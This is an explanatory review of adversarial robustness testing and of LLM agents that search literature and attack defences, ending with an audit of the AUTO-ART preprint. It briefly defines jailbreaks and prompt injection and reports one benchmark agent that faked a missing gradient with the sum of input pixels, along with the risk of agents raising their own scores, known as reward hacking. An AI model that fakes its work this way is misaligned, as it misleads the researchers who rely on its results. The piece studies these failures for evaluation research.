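# LLM agents for adversarial robustness testing and literature synthesis: what they achieve and where they fail

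## How adversarial robustness is tested, and which steps an agent can take over

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered this way, within stated limits, is called an adversarial example. Researchers measure robustness by attacking models, which takes a lot of reading as well as programming. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. Researchers have since begun to hand parts of the work to LLM agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as search, a code editor and a shell. Some agents do literature synthesis (finding, reading and combining papers into claims about what a field has shown), some write and run attacks, and a few systems do both. How far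 anyone should trust the results depends first on what a robustness test can establish, whoever runs it, and this is clearest in image classification.

### One classifier and one limit

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and lorries. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. In the most common test, an attacker may change every one of these values by up to 8, a limit written as 8/255. This limit is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, know and try. A change this small should leave a frog still looking like a frog, so if the classifier's answer changes, the classifier is wrong.

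Ordinary classifiers do very badly on adversarial robustness tests. The RobustBench leaderboard, a public ranking of defended models, includes one normally trained network for reference. It correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images but 0.0% of them under attack. The top-ranked model correctly labels 93.68% of the unaltered images and 73.71% under attack.

The second figure in each pair is the robust accuracy. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, it is

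$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

The indicator is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the minimum is taken over all allowed changes $\delta$. An image therefore counts only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change. Averaging over random noise would be much easier, but it would not measure robustness to an adversary, who does not choose changes at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives an adversary who will attack the system as one reason for worst-case tests.

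Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers search for a bad change instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true class a low score. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it hurts the model more.
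3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeat, from a few dozen to several thousand times.

Each round computes $x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj pulls the image back within the allowed perturbation. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the final image.

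### Why a failed attack proves so little

Suppose some attack, good or bad, returns an allowed change $\delta_i$ for each image. The minimum in the definition can never exceed the value at $\delta_i$, so

$$R(f)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i]$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy that the tester measures. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and equals it only if the attack finds a harmful change wherever one exists. Anyone can verify a successful attack, without trusting whoever produced it, by checking that the altered image respects the limit and running the classifier on it. A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry as one between an attacker, who needs one way past a defence, and a defender, who must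 show that no attack can succeed.

Because of this inequality, careful testers run many attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. An extra attack can lower the bound but never raise it, so using less compute by weakening the attacks makes a model look more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced version of a standard test, with one attack left out, 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images, and reports accuracies about 0.5% above the official ones. The weaker attack could only have raised the figure, though the smaller sample could have moved it either way. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no allowed change alters the answer, but according to Croce and colleagues these bounds are often far below the real value.

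According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term "robust accuracy" became popular as a name for accuracy under one particular PGD attack, so it can mean either a model's true worst-case accuracy or an estimate of it. Published figures are nearly always estimates.

### Gradient masking and the expert re-evaluations

PGD searches for harmful changes to an input by following the slope, or gradient, of the model's loss. If a defence removes that slope, PGD fails to find harmful changes that still exist, and the measured accuracy rises. This defect is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues looked for it in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights (white-box access). Seven relied on gradient masking, and the three researchers broke six of those completely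 and one partly, under the threat model set in each defence's own paper.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, which leaves an attack no gradient to follow. Its paper reported 50% accuracy from the encoding alone at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and 80% when the model was also trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Athalye and colleagues left the defended model unchanged but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combined defence. The combined defence was worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because its adversarial training had used an attack that hardly worked.

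The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit brings no more successes.

The five signs of gradient obfuscation are good reasons to suspect a defence, but other researchers began to treat their absence as evidence that a defence has no such problem. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice because the five signs do not cover every case. An agent is well suited to running such a checklist, but it would miss the same cases.

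As a remedy, the field settled on the adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 almost every new defence paper included an attack described as adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and still got past all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues' work on the k-winners-take-all defence shows what an adaptive attack should involve. The defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input activates a different set of units and makes the loss jump. Its paper claimed 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for the adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack's successes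 seemed to be luck. They then plotted the loss close to unaltered images and found flat plateaus separated by sudden drops, where the local gradient can't guide an attack. So they averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image and followed that instead, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools for a proper test were already in the literature, but that evaluators tended to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Their own expertise went into diagnosing each defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", a claim that attacking agents now test.

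### What AutoAttack and RobustBench settled

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated robustness results to PGD's fixed step size and usual loss, rather than to unusual defences. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein divided the output scores of a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

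Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and continue from the best point so far; one of the two uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it may work against defences that mask them. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the user doesn't have to tune anything. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not a definitive one.

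RobustBench is a leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It standardizes the datasets, perturbation limits and attack suite, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the results defenders report. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard.

A fixed procedure covers only the models it handles well. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers that behave randomly and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them. AutoAttack sometimes overestimates the robustness of admitted models too. A k-winners-take-all network was admitted despite these restrictions, with a claimed accuracy under attack of 52.4% in the defence's paper. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and simply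 restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. The maintainers then added an automatic warning for results where the gradient-free attack does noticeably better than the others. They also added a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which affects the ranking near the top of the table. A defence called MeanSparse would lead with 75.28% on AutoAttack alone, but a tailored attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, just below the current leader. For a model containing a neural differential equation, the lowest accuracy found is 64.20%, about seven points below its AutoAttack result of 71.28%.

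Other omissions come from the rankings' design. Each ranking uses a single limit, and *Adversarial Frontiers* cites earlier work showing that a failing attack can look like real robustness when tested at only one fixed limit. *VanillaBench* states that the rankings have no undefended models for comparison, which is nearly right (the CIFAR-10 list has one, in last place). Readers therefore cannot easily see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not make a model safe in deployment, where attackers need not respect a limit on pixel values.

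*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, splits known attacks into reusable parts and uses a program to search for the combination that works best on a given defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. So some adaptation can be automated, at least when somebody has already written down the parts. AutoAttack is a fixed suite, however, so these results don't compare the search with an expert who has studied the defence.

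### Language models and the need for a judge

Attacks on language models come mainly in two forms. A jailbreak is a text input that bypasses a model's safeguards so that it produces content it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. White-box access means the same as before, but many of the most used models are available only through a company's interface, where outsiders see neither weights nor gradients and may not learn that the model has changed.

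The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its stated goal. For an image classifier, ASR can be calculated from accuracy with and without an attack. The leader on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so an attacker succeeds on about 21% of the images that it would otherwise get right. With text, both parts of the old definition become vague. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that text has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on changes to an image, since any text might be an attack, and that "harmful" output has no formal definition. A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two class labels, but an attack on a language model needs a judge to decide whether the answer really helps with the forbidden request. The judge can be a person,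 a program that looks for certain words or, most often now, another language model.

The results therefore depend on the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's verdict from the success criterion it stands in for, such as what an expert reading the company's policy would decide. The reported numbers count verdicts, but readers want to know whether the criterion was met. This weakens the asymmetry from image classification. A jailbreak still proves a weakness, but only if it really succeeded, and a judge that counts every non-refusal as harmful will report weaknesses that do not exist.

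Two success rates may also measure different things. One study may give each attack a single try, while another gives it a hundred and counts a success if any of them works. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred. The same attack on the same model can therefore score 1% or 63%, and collecting more data would not remove the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mismatch to comparing the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year rate under another.

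### The six steps of a pipeline

A system that starts from the literature and ends with a robustness score has to complete six steps. Running a fixed test suite on an ordinary image classifier doesn't need an agent, since the RobustBench library does it in two lines of code. An agent is more useful for the other steps, and for defences that a fixed suite handles badly.

1. Find the papers. The typical error is omission, because an attack paper that the agent misses is an attack that nobody runs. A loose automatic filter followed by checks by hand reduces the risk; Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected published defences that way.
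2. Extract the claims. A usable claim gives the accuracy together with the dataset, the limit and what the attacker knows. The typical error is to lose a condition or stretch a result. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a system for both synthesis and testing, says that Croce and Hein documented more than 10 points of overestimation "in most cases". They reported 13 models out of more than 50, about a quarter.
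3. Choose the attacks. The typical error is the one that Tramèr and colleagues found in human work, a familiar attack that beat some other defence and does not fit this one.
4. Write the code. Here the danger is a program that runs without complaint and attacks nothing. One agent that Carlini and colleagues tested got round a missing gradient by supplying an invented one, the sum of the input pixels.
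5. Run and score. The run may stop too early, the altered images may exceed the limit, or the judge may be wrong. An agent that sees its own score may also raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
6. Report. The typical error is to present an upper bound as the robustness itself. By this stage a missed paper, an ill-fitting attack, faulty gradient code or an early stop may each have weakened the test, and every one of them makes the model look better. After a failed attack the most a report can properly claim is that these attacks, with this much computing, did not find a way through.

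## How accurate machine-written literature reviews are

A robustness pipeline starts by finding papers and extracting their claims, and an error in either step carries through to the final score. Much of the evidence on how well language models do these two steps comes from other sciences, which need them too.

Language models often make up citations when they write reviews from memory. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 78–90% of the time when asked about recent literature in fields such as computer science and biomedicine. Review tools therefore search for papers first and write from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

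### How a review agent works

OpenScholar, the system that Asai and colleagues built, answers a scientific question in five steps:

1. Query. The system runs three searches. One compares the question with 234 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and takes the 100 closest. Each passage is a block of 250 words with the paper's title attached. Another search sends keywords to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. The last takes ten results from a web search of academic sites.
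2. Ranking. A separate model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. Papers with many citations get a higher score, and no paper may contribute more than three passages.
3. Passage extraction. The best passages go to the model that writes the answer. This model works from excerpts and never sees a whole paper. If a paper from the web search is not open access, it sees at most the abstract.
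4. Drafting. The model writes an answer in which each citation points to a passage. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment mentions missing material, and revises.
5. Citation check. The same model checks that the passages support every claim that needs a source, and adds a citation where one is missing.

Asai and colleagues summarise the basic method as

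$$y,\,C=G(x,\,R(x,D))$$

where $x$ is the question, $D$ the collection of papers, $R$ the search, $G$ the writing model, $y$ the answer and $C$ its citations. The writing model can cite only what the search returns. The citation check uses the same passages, so it can catch an unsupported claim but has no way to notice a missing paper. The comments in step 4 can set off a new search, but only if the model suspects that something is missing.

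*Medea* describes an agent for biomedical discovery that uses a similar sequence. A language model picks search terms and sends them to two academic databases. The agent then removes duplicates by comparing exact titles and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), scores each remaining paper for relevance and type of study, and writes a report from those that pass.

### Four measures of accuracy

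People often ask whether a machine-written review is accurate as if one number could settle it. At least four different things can go wrong, and each needs its own measure:

- Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the search finds.
- Existence is the share of cited works that are real.
- Bibliographic accuracy is the share of real cited works with the right authors, title, year and version.
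- Support is the share of cited claims that the cited passage really backs up.

Recall is the hardest to measure, because somebody has to know what the relevant papers are. *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* takes the answer from published systematic reviews, in which medical researchers search for and select studies by a fixed protocol. The model under test receives a review's topic and writes a query for a database such as PubMed. Its score is

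$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{\text{included studies among the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{all studies the review included}}$$

with $k$ set to 100 or 500. A study that the human reviewers missed doesn't enter the calculation, so a perfect score means only that the search found everything they had included.

A checker needs only the finished review and the works it cites to test whether those works exist, whether their bibliographic details are accurate and whether they support the review's claims. A review that cites a single paper correctly can score 100% on all three tests, however much literature it leaves out. A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false, because the source can be wrong or out of date. The OpenScholar paper, for example, gives its system's lead in correctness over PaperQA2, a rival system, as 7% in the abstract and 6% in the introduction, and either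 number could pass a citation check.

### Invented citations in accepted papers

Two audits looked for non-existent references in papers that conferences had already accepted. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 such references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and flagged every citation it could not find through web search, academic databases or a DOI. Its staff then checked the flagged citations by hand, which left the 100 references. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

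GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published the full text of each citation, so anyone can look them up. If anything, the count is probably too low, because the hand check removed false alarms but could not catch invented citations that the scanner had missed.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the set. More than 100 of those EMNLP papers were in the main programme or in Findings, a companion volume for accepted papers, so the problem extends beyond workshops.

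These audits don't measure the error rate of any review tool, because nobody knows how much of each paper a model wrote or how many invented citations the authors deleted before submission. The rate per citation is also low. Assuming the scanned NeurIPS papers had 40 references each, 100 invented ones would be about one in 1,900. GPT-4o's 78–90% came from a model answering without search, and the models in that comparison date from 2024. The audits do show that expert reviewers cannot be relied on to notice an invented reference, which matters to anyone counting on human readers to catch a review agent's mistakes.

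Nonexistent references are nevertheless the easiest of the four problems to fix, since a program can look up every reference. A system that cites only passages it has retrieved is also unlikely to invent a paper. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations were as accurate as those of human experts.

### Expert preference and errors in extracted data

Asai and colleagues also compared whole answers. They assembled 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote long answers to some of the questions, taking about an hour for each. Sixteen scientists then compared machine answers with 108 of the human ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o to write, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without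 search only 31% or 32% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

The 51% result is effectively a tie, since chance could move it by about nine points either way if each of the 108 answers counts once. The 70% result is a clear win, but over an hour's work by one researcher, far less than a systematic review takes. The advantage came mainly from coverage and organisation. Readers can judge organisation from the page, but they will notice a missing paper only if they already know about it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that scientists find these answers useful, but much weaker evidence of how many of the relevant papers the answers include.

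A robustness review also has to extract numbers from papers, and the only available measurement of accuracy on this task comes from a user study in *SciDaSynth*, which describes a tool that uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to extract structured data. People worked faster with the tool and were about as accurate as people without it, but both groups scored below 90% accuracy on simple questions. Newer models may well do better. The accuracy of people without the tool is the more lasting result, because it means that a person who checks an agent's table will also make mistakes.

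Errors of this size add up when a claim has several parts. If an extractor gets each of the four parts of a robustness claim (the accuracy, the dataset, the limit on the attack and the attacker's knowledge) right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ of claims, so about a third of the rows in the resulting table would contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster in badly written papers, so the true share could be smaller.

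*Machines like us scientists?*, a review of three literature tools for biomedical researchers, notes that Scopus AI answers from abstracts and bibliographic records rather than full papers. The review argues that this gives the abstract too much weight and does not produce a critical assessment of the original data. Scopus AI also leaves out retracted papers, which is a sensible safeguard in medicine but helps little in adversarial robustness research. A successful attack on a defence isn't normally grounds for retraction, so the defence paper stays in the database with its original claim intact.

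### From 612,495 papers to 46 working defences

The most direct evidence from adversarial robustness comes from AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which agents attack published defences. To build it, Carlini and colleagues had to find defences against adversarial examples whose code still ran. They started with nearly everything uploaded over ten years to arXiv, the server on which most machine-learning papers first appear. Their preprint of March 2025 describes what happened at each stage:

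| Stage | Who or what did it | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect arXiv papers | Program | 612,495 |
| Keep papers on adversarial machine learning | Naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Keep possible defences | GPT-4o, shown a few examples | 1,652 |
| Keep papers that link to a code repository | Filter on the papers' text | not given |
| Keep clear defences with code that differ from one another | The researchers, by hand | 211 |
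| Keep defences whose code runs | The researchers, by hand | 46 |

The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and other people had re-implemented some of them.

The two classifiers removed 99.7% of the 612,495 papers, which were too many to read by hand. Carlini and colleagues set up the GPT-4o stage to accept a fairly high rate of false alarms so that it would miss few defences. But they report no recall for either classifier, so the number of defences missed is unknown. This matters little for a benchmark, which needs varied examples rather than all of them, but a review that claims to cover the field would need to report recall.

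People made the decisions that needed knowledge of attacks. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that differ in how the model learns but not in ways that matter to an attacker, so an attack on one would probably work on the others. A word-based filter cannot detect this similarity, so the researchers chose one or a few papers of each kind. The 46 papers are therefore not a representative sample of defences, and any average over them applies only to this selection.

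Running the code was the other manual stage, and 165 of the 211 papers dropped out there, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Carlini and colleagues stress that this does not make the papers wrong. Still, reviewers are limited in what they can check, because public code often won't run even after specialists have worked on it for several hours.

This careful list also contains bibliographic errors. Its 46 entries include two papers listed twice, one on label smoothing and one on a nearest-neighbour defence, so there are 44 distinct papers. The two entries in each pair link to the same arXiv record and differ in how the title is capitalized. A duplicate filter that compares exact titles, as Medea's does, could easily miss such duplicates if it is case-sensitive. Comparing identifiers would catch them.

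The benchmark also exists in two versions. In the preprint, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the abstract of the version published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Carlini and colleagues report 37% for a combination of several agents that included a newer model. That abstract has no filtering counts, so the numbers in the table come from the preprint. A review tool that finds only the preprint will report the outdated 21% figure, even if its citation is real, its details are correct and a passage in the paper supports it.

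### Keeping a list current

Reviews of this field go out of date quickly. Carlini used to maintain a public list of adversarial-example papers, but it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university now continues the list automatically. Every week, a word-frequency classifier trained on the original list's 13,697 papers scores new arXiv papers, and the page shows those that score at least 40%. By 1 September 2026, the page had collected 2,806 papers in less than a year, or about eight a day.

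Waseda University reports that the classifier scored an AUC of 0.998 on a held-out test, meaning that it scores a random paper from the list higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. A classifier with this AUC can still accept many unrelated papers, because they far outnumber the relevant ones. In a crawl as large as Carlini's, a filter that wrongly accepted one unrelated paper in 500 would let in about 1,200.

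The score also measures how closely a paper's wording resembles the old list, not how much the paper matters. Among the August 2026 entries, a barely relevant paper on web firewalls that detect SQL injection (a conventional attack on databases) scores 73%. *Fair ASR*, which re-evaluates jailbreaks by giving every attack the same number of calls to the target, scores 69%, although it could change how a reviewer reads dozens of other results. A 70% cut-off would keep the firewall paper and exclude *Fair ASR*.

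### Why robustness results are hard to combine

A reader of medical trials can often average their results, because each trial gives a noisy estimate of the same effect. Robustness figures are upper bounds, so if several attacks leave a model with accuracies $U_1,\dots,U_m$ under the same threat model and on the same test images, only the lowest counts:

$$R(f)\le\min(U_1,\dots,U_m)$$

Averaging a model's accuracy across attacks isn't useful, because adding ten weak attacks to one strong one would raise the average without making the model any safer. A reviewer shouldn't trust the majority result either. Ten papers that report 50% accuracy and one that reports 1% can all be correct if the last one used a stronger attack.

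The minimum is only valid for results obtained under the same conditions, which vary a lot between papers. In their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues used the usual limits on how much an attacker may change an image, which are 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the same scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 is about 0.03, so the attacker may change a digit nearly ten times as much as a photograph. A table that lists robust accuracy without the limit would make the two results look comparable. The same problem arises if the table doesn't distinguish attacks that use the model's gradients from attacks that use only its outputs.

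Later papers also overturn earlier ones unusually often. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that subsequent work showed to be ineffective. They add that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break many at once, ten in one case and thirteen in another. This makes corrections harder to find with a search engine than the original claims. The original claim has its own paper, usually with the defence's name in the title, while the correction may be a few paragraphs in a more general paper.

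Ranking by citations makes recent attacks even harder to find, because they have had little time to collect any. Recent attacks may also be missing from the collection. OpenScholar's store ran to October 2024, and Asai and colleagues evaluated it using a version that ended in January 2023. Any attack published later could reach the writing model only through the keyword and web searches.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that adversarial research on language models deals with less clearly defined problems than earlier work on small image perturbations did. A reviewer therefore has to extract, along with every success rate, the number of tries and the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded.

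### A missed break, step by step

The k-winners-take-all defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. A review of this defence can be correct in every detail and still mislead. In the hypothetical run below, somebody asks a review agent built like OpenScholar how robust the defence is, and each step uses the design described above.

The agent searches for the defence by name. Passages from the original paper match the question well because each carries the title *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, which contains the name. Passages from the attack paper carry the title *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which does not name the defence. That paper covers thirteen defences, and the 250-word passage that reports the break, with the figure of 0.16%, may not name the one it refers to. The ranking model puts three passages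 from the original paper near the top and the passage reporting the break below the cutoff.

The writing model now drafts a sentence saying that k-winners-take-all keeps 50.0% accuracy at 8/255. Its comments on the draft might prompt a search for later attacks on the defence, which could correct the answer. If they prompt a search for results on other datasets instead, the system misses the attack that broke the defence. The citation check then passes the sentence because it matches the passage.

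This sentence scores 100% on existence, bibliographic accuracy and support. Its recall is 50% if only these two papers count as relevant, but calculating that requires already knowing about the attack. In a longer review with 100 relevant papers, missing only the attack paper would leave recall at 99%. Yet the reported accuracy would be about 300 times the best known upper bound, and a developer who relied on it would choose a defence that stops almost nothing.

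Searching the papers that cite the original defence would probably have found the break, because an attack paper has to cite the defence it attacks. None of OpenScholar's three searches follows citations. An agent that found both results would still have to combine them correctly. It could easily write that reported accuracy "ranges from 0.16% to 50.0%", as a reviewer might for a drug that works better in some patients than in others. But both figures are upper bounds on the same defence's accuracy at the same limit, so the lower one, 0.16%, replaces 50.0%.

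## An audit of AUTO-ART, which joins a review to a test suite

A review that misses one paper can present a broken defence as sound, and a system that picks its tests from that review will carry the mistake into its measurements. *Auto-ART*, an April 2026 preprint by independent researcher Abhijit Talluri, joins reviewing and testing in this way. The first half reviews the literature on robustness evaluation and ranks five gaps in it. The second half presents AUTO-ART, an open-source Python program with a module for each gap.

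Talluri's main claims are that the program detects gradient masking in 92% of cases, that its fast score ranks models much as the full AutoAttack suite does, and that its tests with several kinds of image change lower measured robustness by 23.5 percentage points. Readers can recalculate many of the preprint's figures from its tables, and several of the results differ from those it reports. There appears to be only a first version in circulation and no published reply.

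Talluri doesn't say whether a language model wrote any of the review, but some sections contain lines that read like instructions to one. The synthesis opens with a word limit and "No hedging", and the knowledge map with "clean format, no prose". A model most likely drafted these sections from prompts, though a person could have written the same lines as a record of the method. Talluri doesn't describe the program itself as an LLM agent. It runs six phases in a fixed order from a configuration file. The errors are still informative, because an agent doing the same job would also have to read the papers, copy the formulas and choose the thresholds.

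### Nine sources and five gaps

The review covers nine sources. Seven are conference papers:

- Croce and Hein's paper on AutoAttack;
- AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark in which agents attack published defences;
- *RDI*, in which Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduce a fast robustness score;
- MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues that tests models against many attacks;
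- a paper on training models continually as new attacks appear;
- a paper on gradient masking in TRADES, a common form of adversarial training;
- a paper on diffusion purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it.

The other two are RobustBench and OpenRT, a toolkit for attacking language models. The abstract calls all nine peer-reviewed, but *Auto-ART*'s table lists OpenRT as a software artifact with "No proceedings text".

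Talluri applied seven "protocols" to the nine: tracing citation chains, looking for gaps, auditing methods, combining findings, questioning assumptions, mapping the field and summarising it for lay readers. He gives criteria for choosing sources but no search terms, databases or count of papers screened, so nobody can estimate the review's recall. The 55 references have at least one serious omission, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences. That paper is some of the best evidence against the assumption the review ranks as the riskiest in the field, that "a fixed attack suite represents safety".

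The citation chains go wrong for a related reason. Talluri allows links only between the nine sources, so gradient masking appears to originate with Croce and Hein in 2020. His own related work section credits Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with cataloguing the problem in 2018, but their paper is not one of the nine.

In the related-work section, Talluri overstates Croce and Hein's result as a drop of more than 10 points "in most cases". The section on citation chains uses "often", which is fair for 13 models. The synthesis, written under the instruction not to hedge, applies the drop to more than 50 models.

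The most consequential misreading concerns RDI. Song and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, but also a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another, and two transformer models for speech. Talluri writes that they tested only convolutional networks and acknowledged this as a limitation. Their conclusion mentions no such limitation and claims broad applicability. One vision transformer on one dataset is weak evidence, and Talluri could fairly have asked for more. But his stronger claim is the basis for the review's fourth gap, one of its eight untested assumptions, part of one of its five contradictions, its choice of weakest paper and one of its three proposals for future research.

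Talluri says the conclusions in his five contradictions "cannot simultaneously hold". In two of them, he sets a paper against "Prior" work or "Users", which are not among the nine sources. In a third, he describes Croce and Hein as treating average robustness as a guide to the worst case, but AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. In a fourth, he sets RDI against AutoAdvExBench, which measures how well agents attack and doesn't test RDI. The fifth is about whether fixed suites are reliable, and Croce and Hein themselves called theirs a minimal test.

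To rank the gaps, Talluri scores each from 1 to 5 for safety relevance, breadth of deployment and strength of evidence, and multiplies the three scores:

| Gap | Product of scores | Module in AUTO-ART |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to the worst of several attacks | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Tests with five kinds of change, reporting the mean and the worst |
| Agents that break exercises but not real defence code | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Attacks on agents through web pages and retrieved documents |
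| Randomised defences that collapse under proper testing | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 | Repeated runs of each defence |
| Whether RDI works beyond convolutional networks | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 | A comparison of RDI with full attacks |
| Robustness as new attacks appear | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | An attack selector that remembers past results, and a monitor for drift |

The five ranks are based on only three different products. Talluri gives no rules for awarding the scores and mentions no second rater. One extra point for safety would move the third gap above the second.

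The second row also pairs a gap with a module that doesn't address it. The gap is whether agents' success at attacking simplified exercises predicts their success at attacking real code. The module tests whether hidden instructions can mislead agents that are themselves the targets, so none of its results could narrow the gap. The pairing would look right in a keyword match because both involve agents and attacks.

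### The feature-separation score

AUTO-ART's six phases are screening, attacks, tests of defences, a comparison with regulations and standards, a report, and a pass-or-fail decision. Talluri calls the screening phase the design's main contribution. Screening uses little compute to calculate two numbers, one of which is RDI, before the slow attacks begin.

Shortly before a classifier gives its answer, it has turned each image into a list of numbers, called features. Images of frogs should have similar features, and images of ships should have features far from those of frogs. Song and colleagues measure this in four steps:

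1. Run unaltered test images through the model and group them by the class that the model predicts.
2. Average the features in each group to find its centre.
3. Compute $d$, the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its group.
4. Compute $D$, the average distance from the groups' centres to the centre of all groups.

The score is

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{D-d}{\max(D,d)}$$

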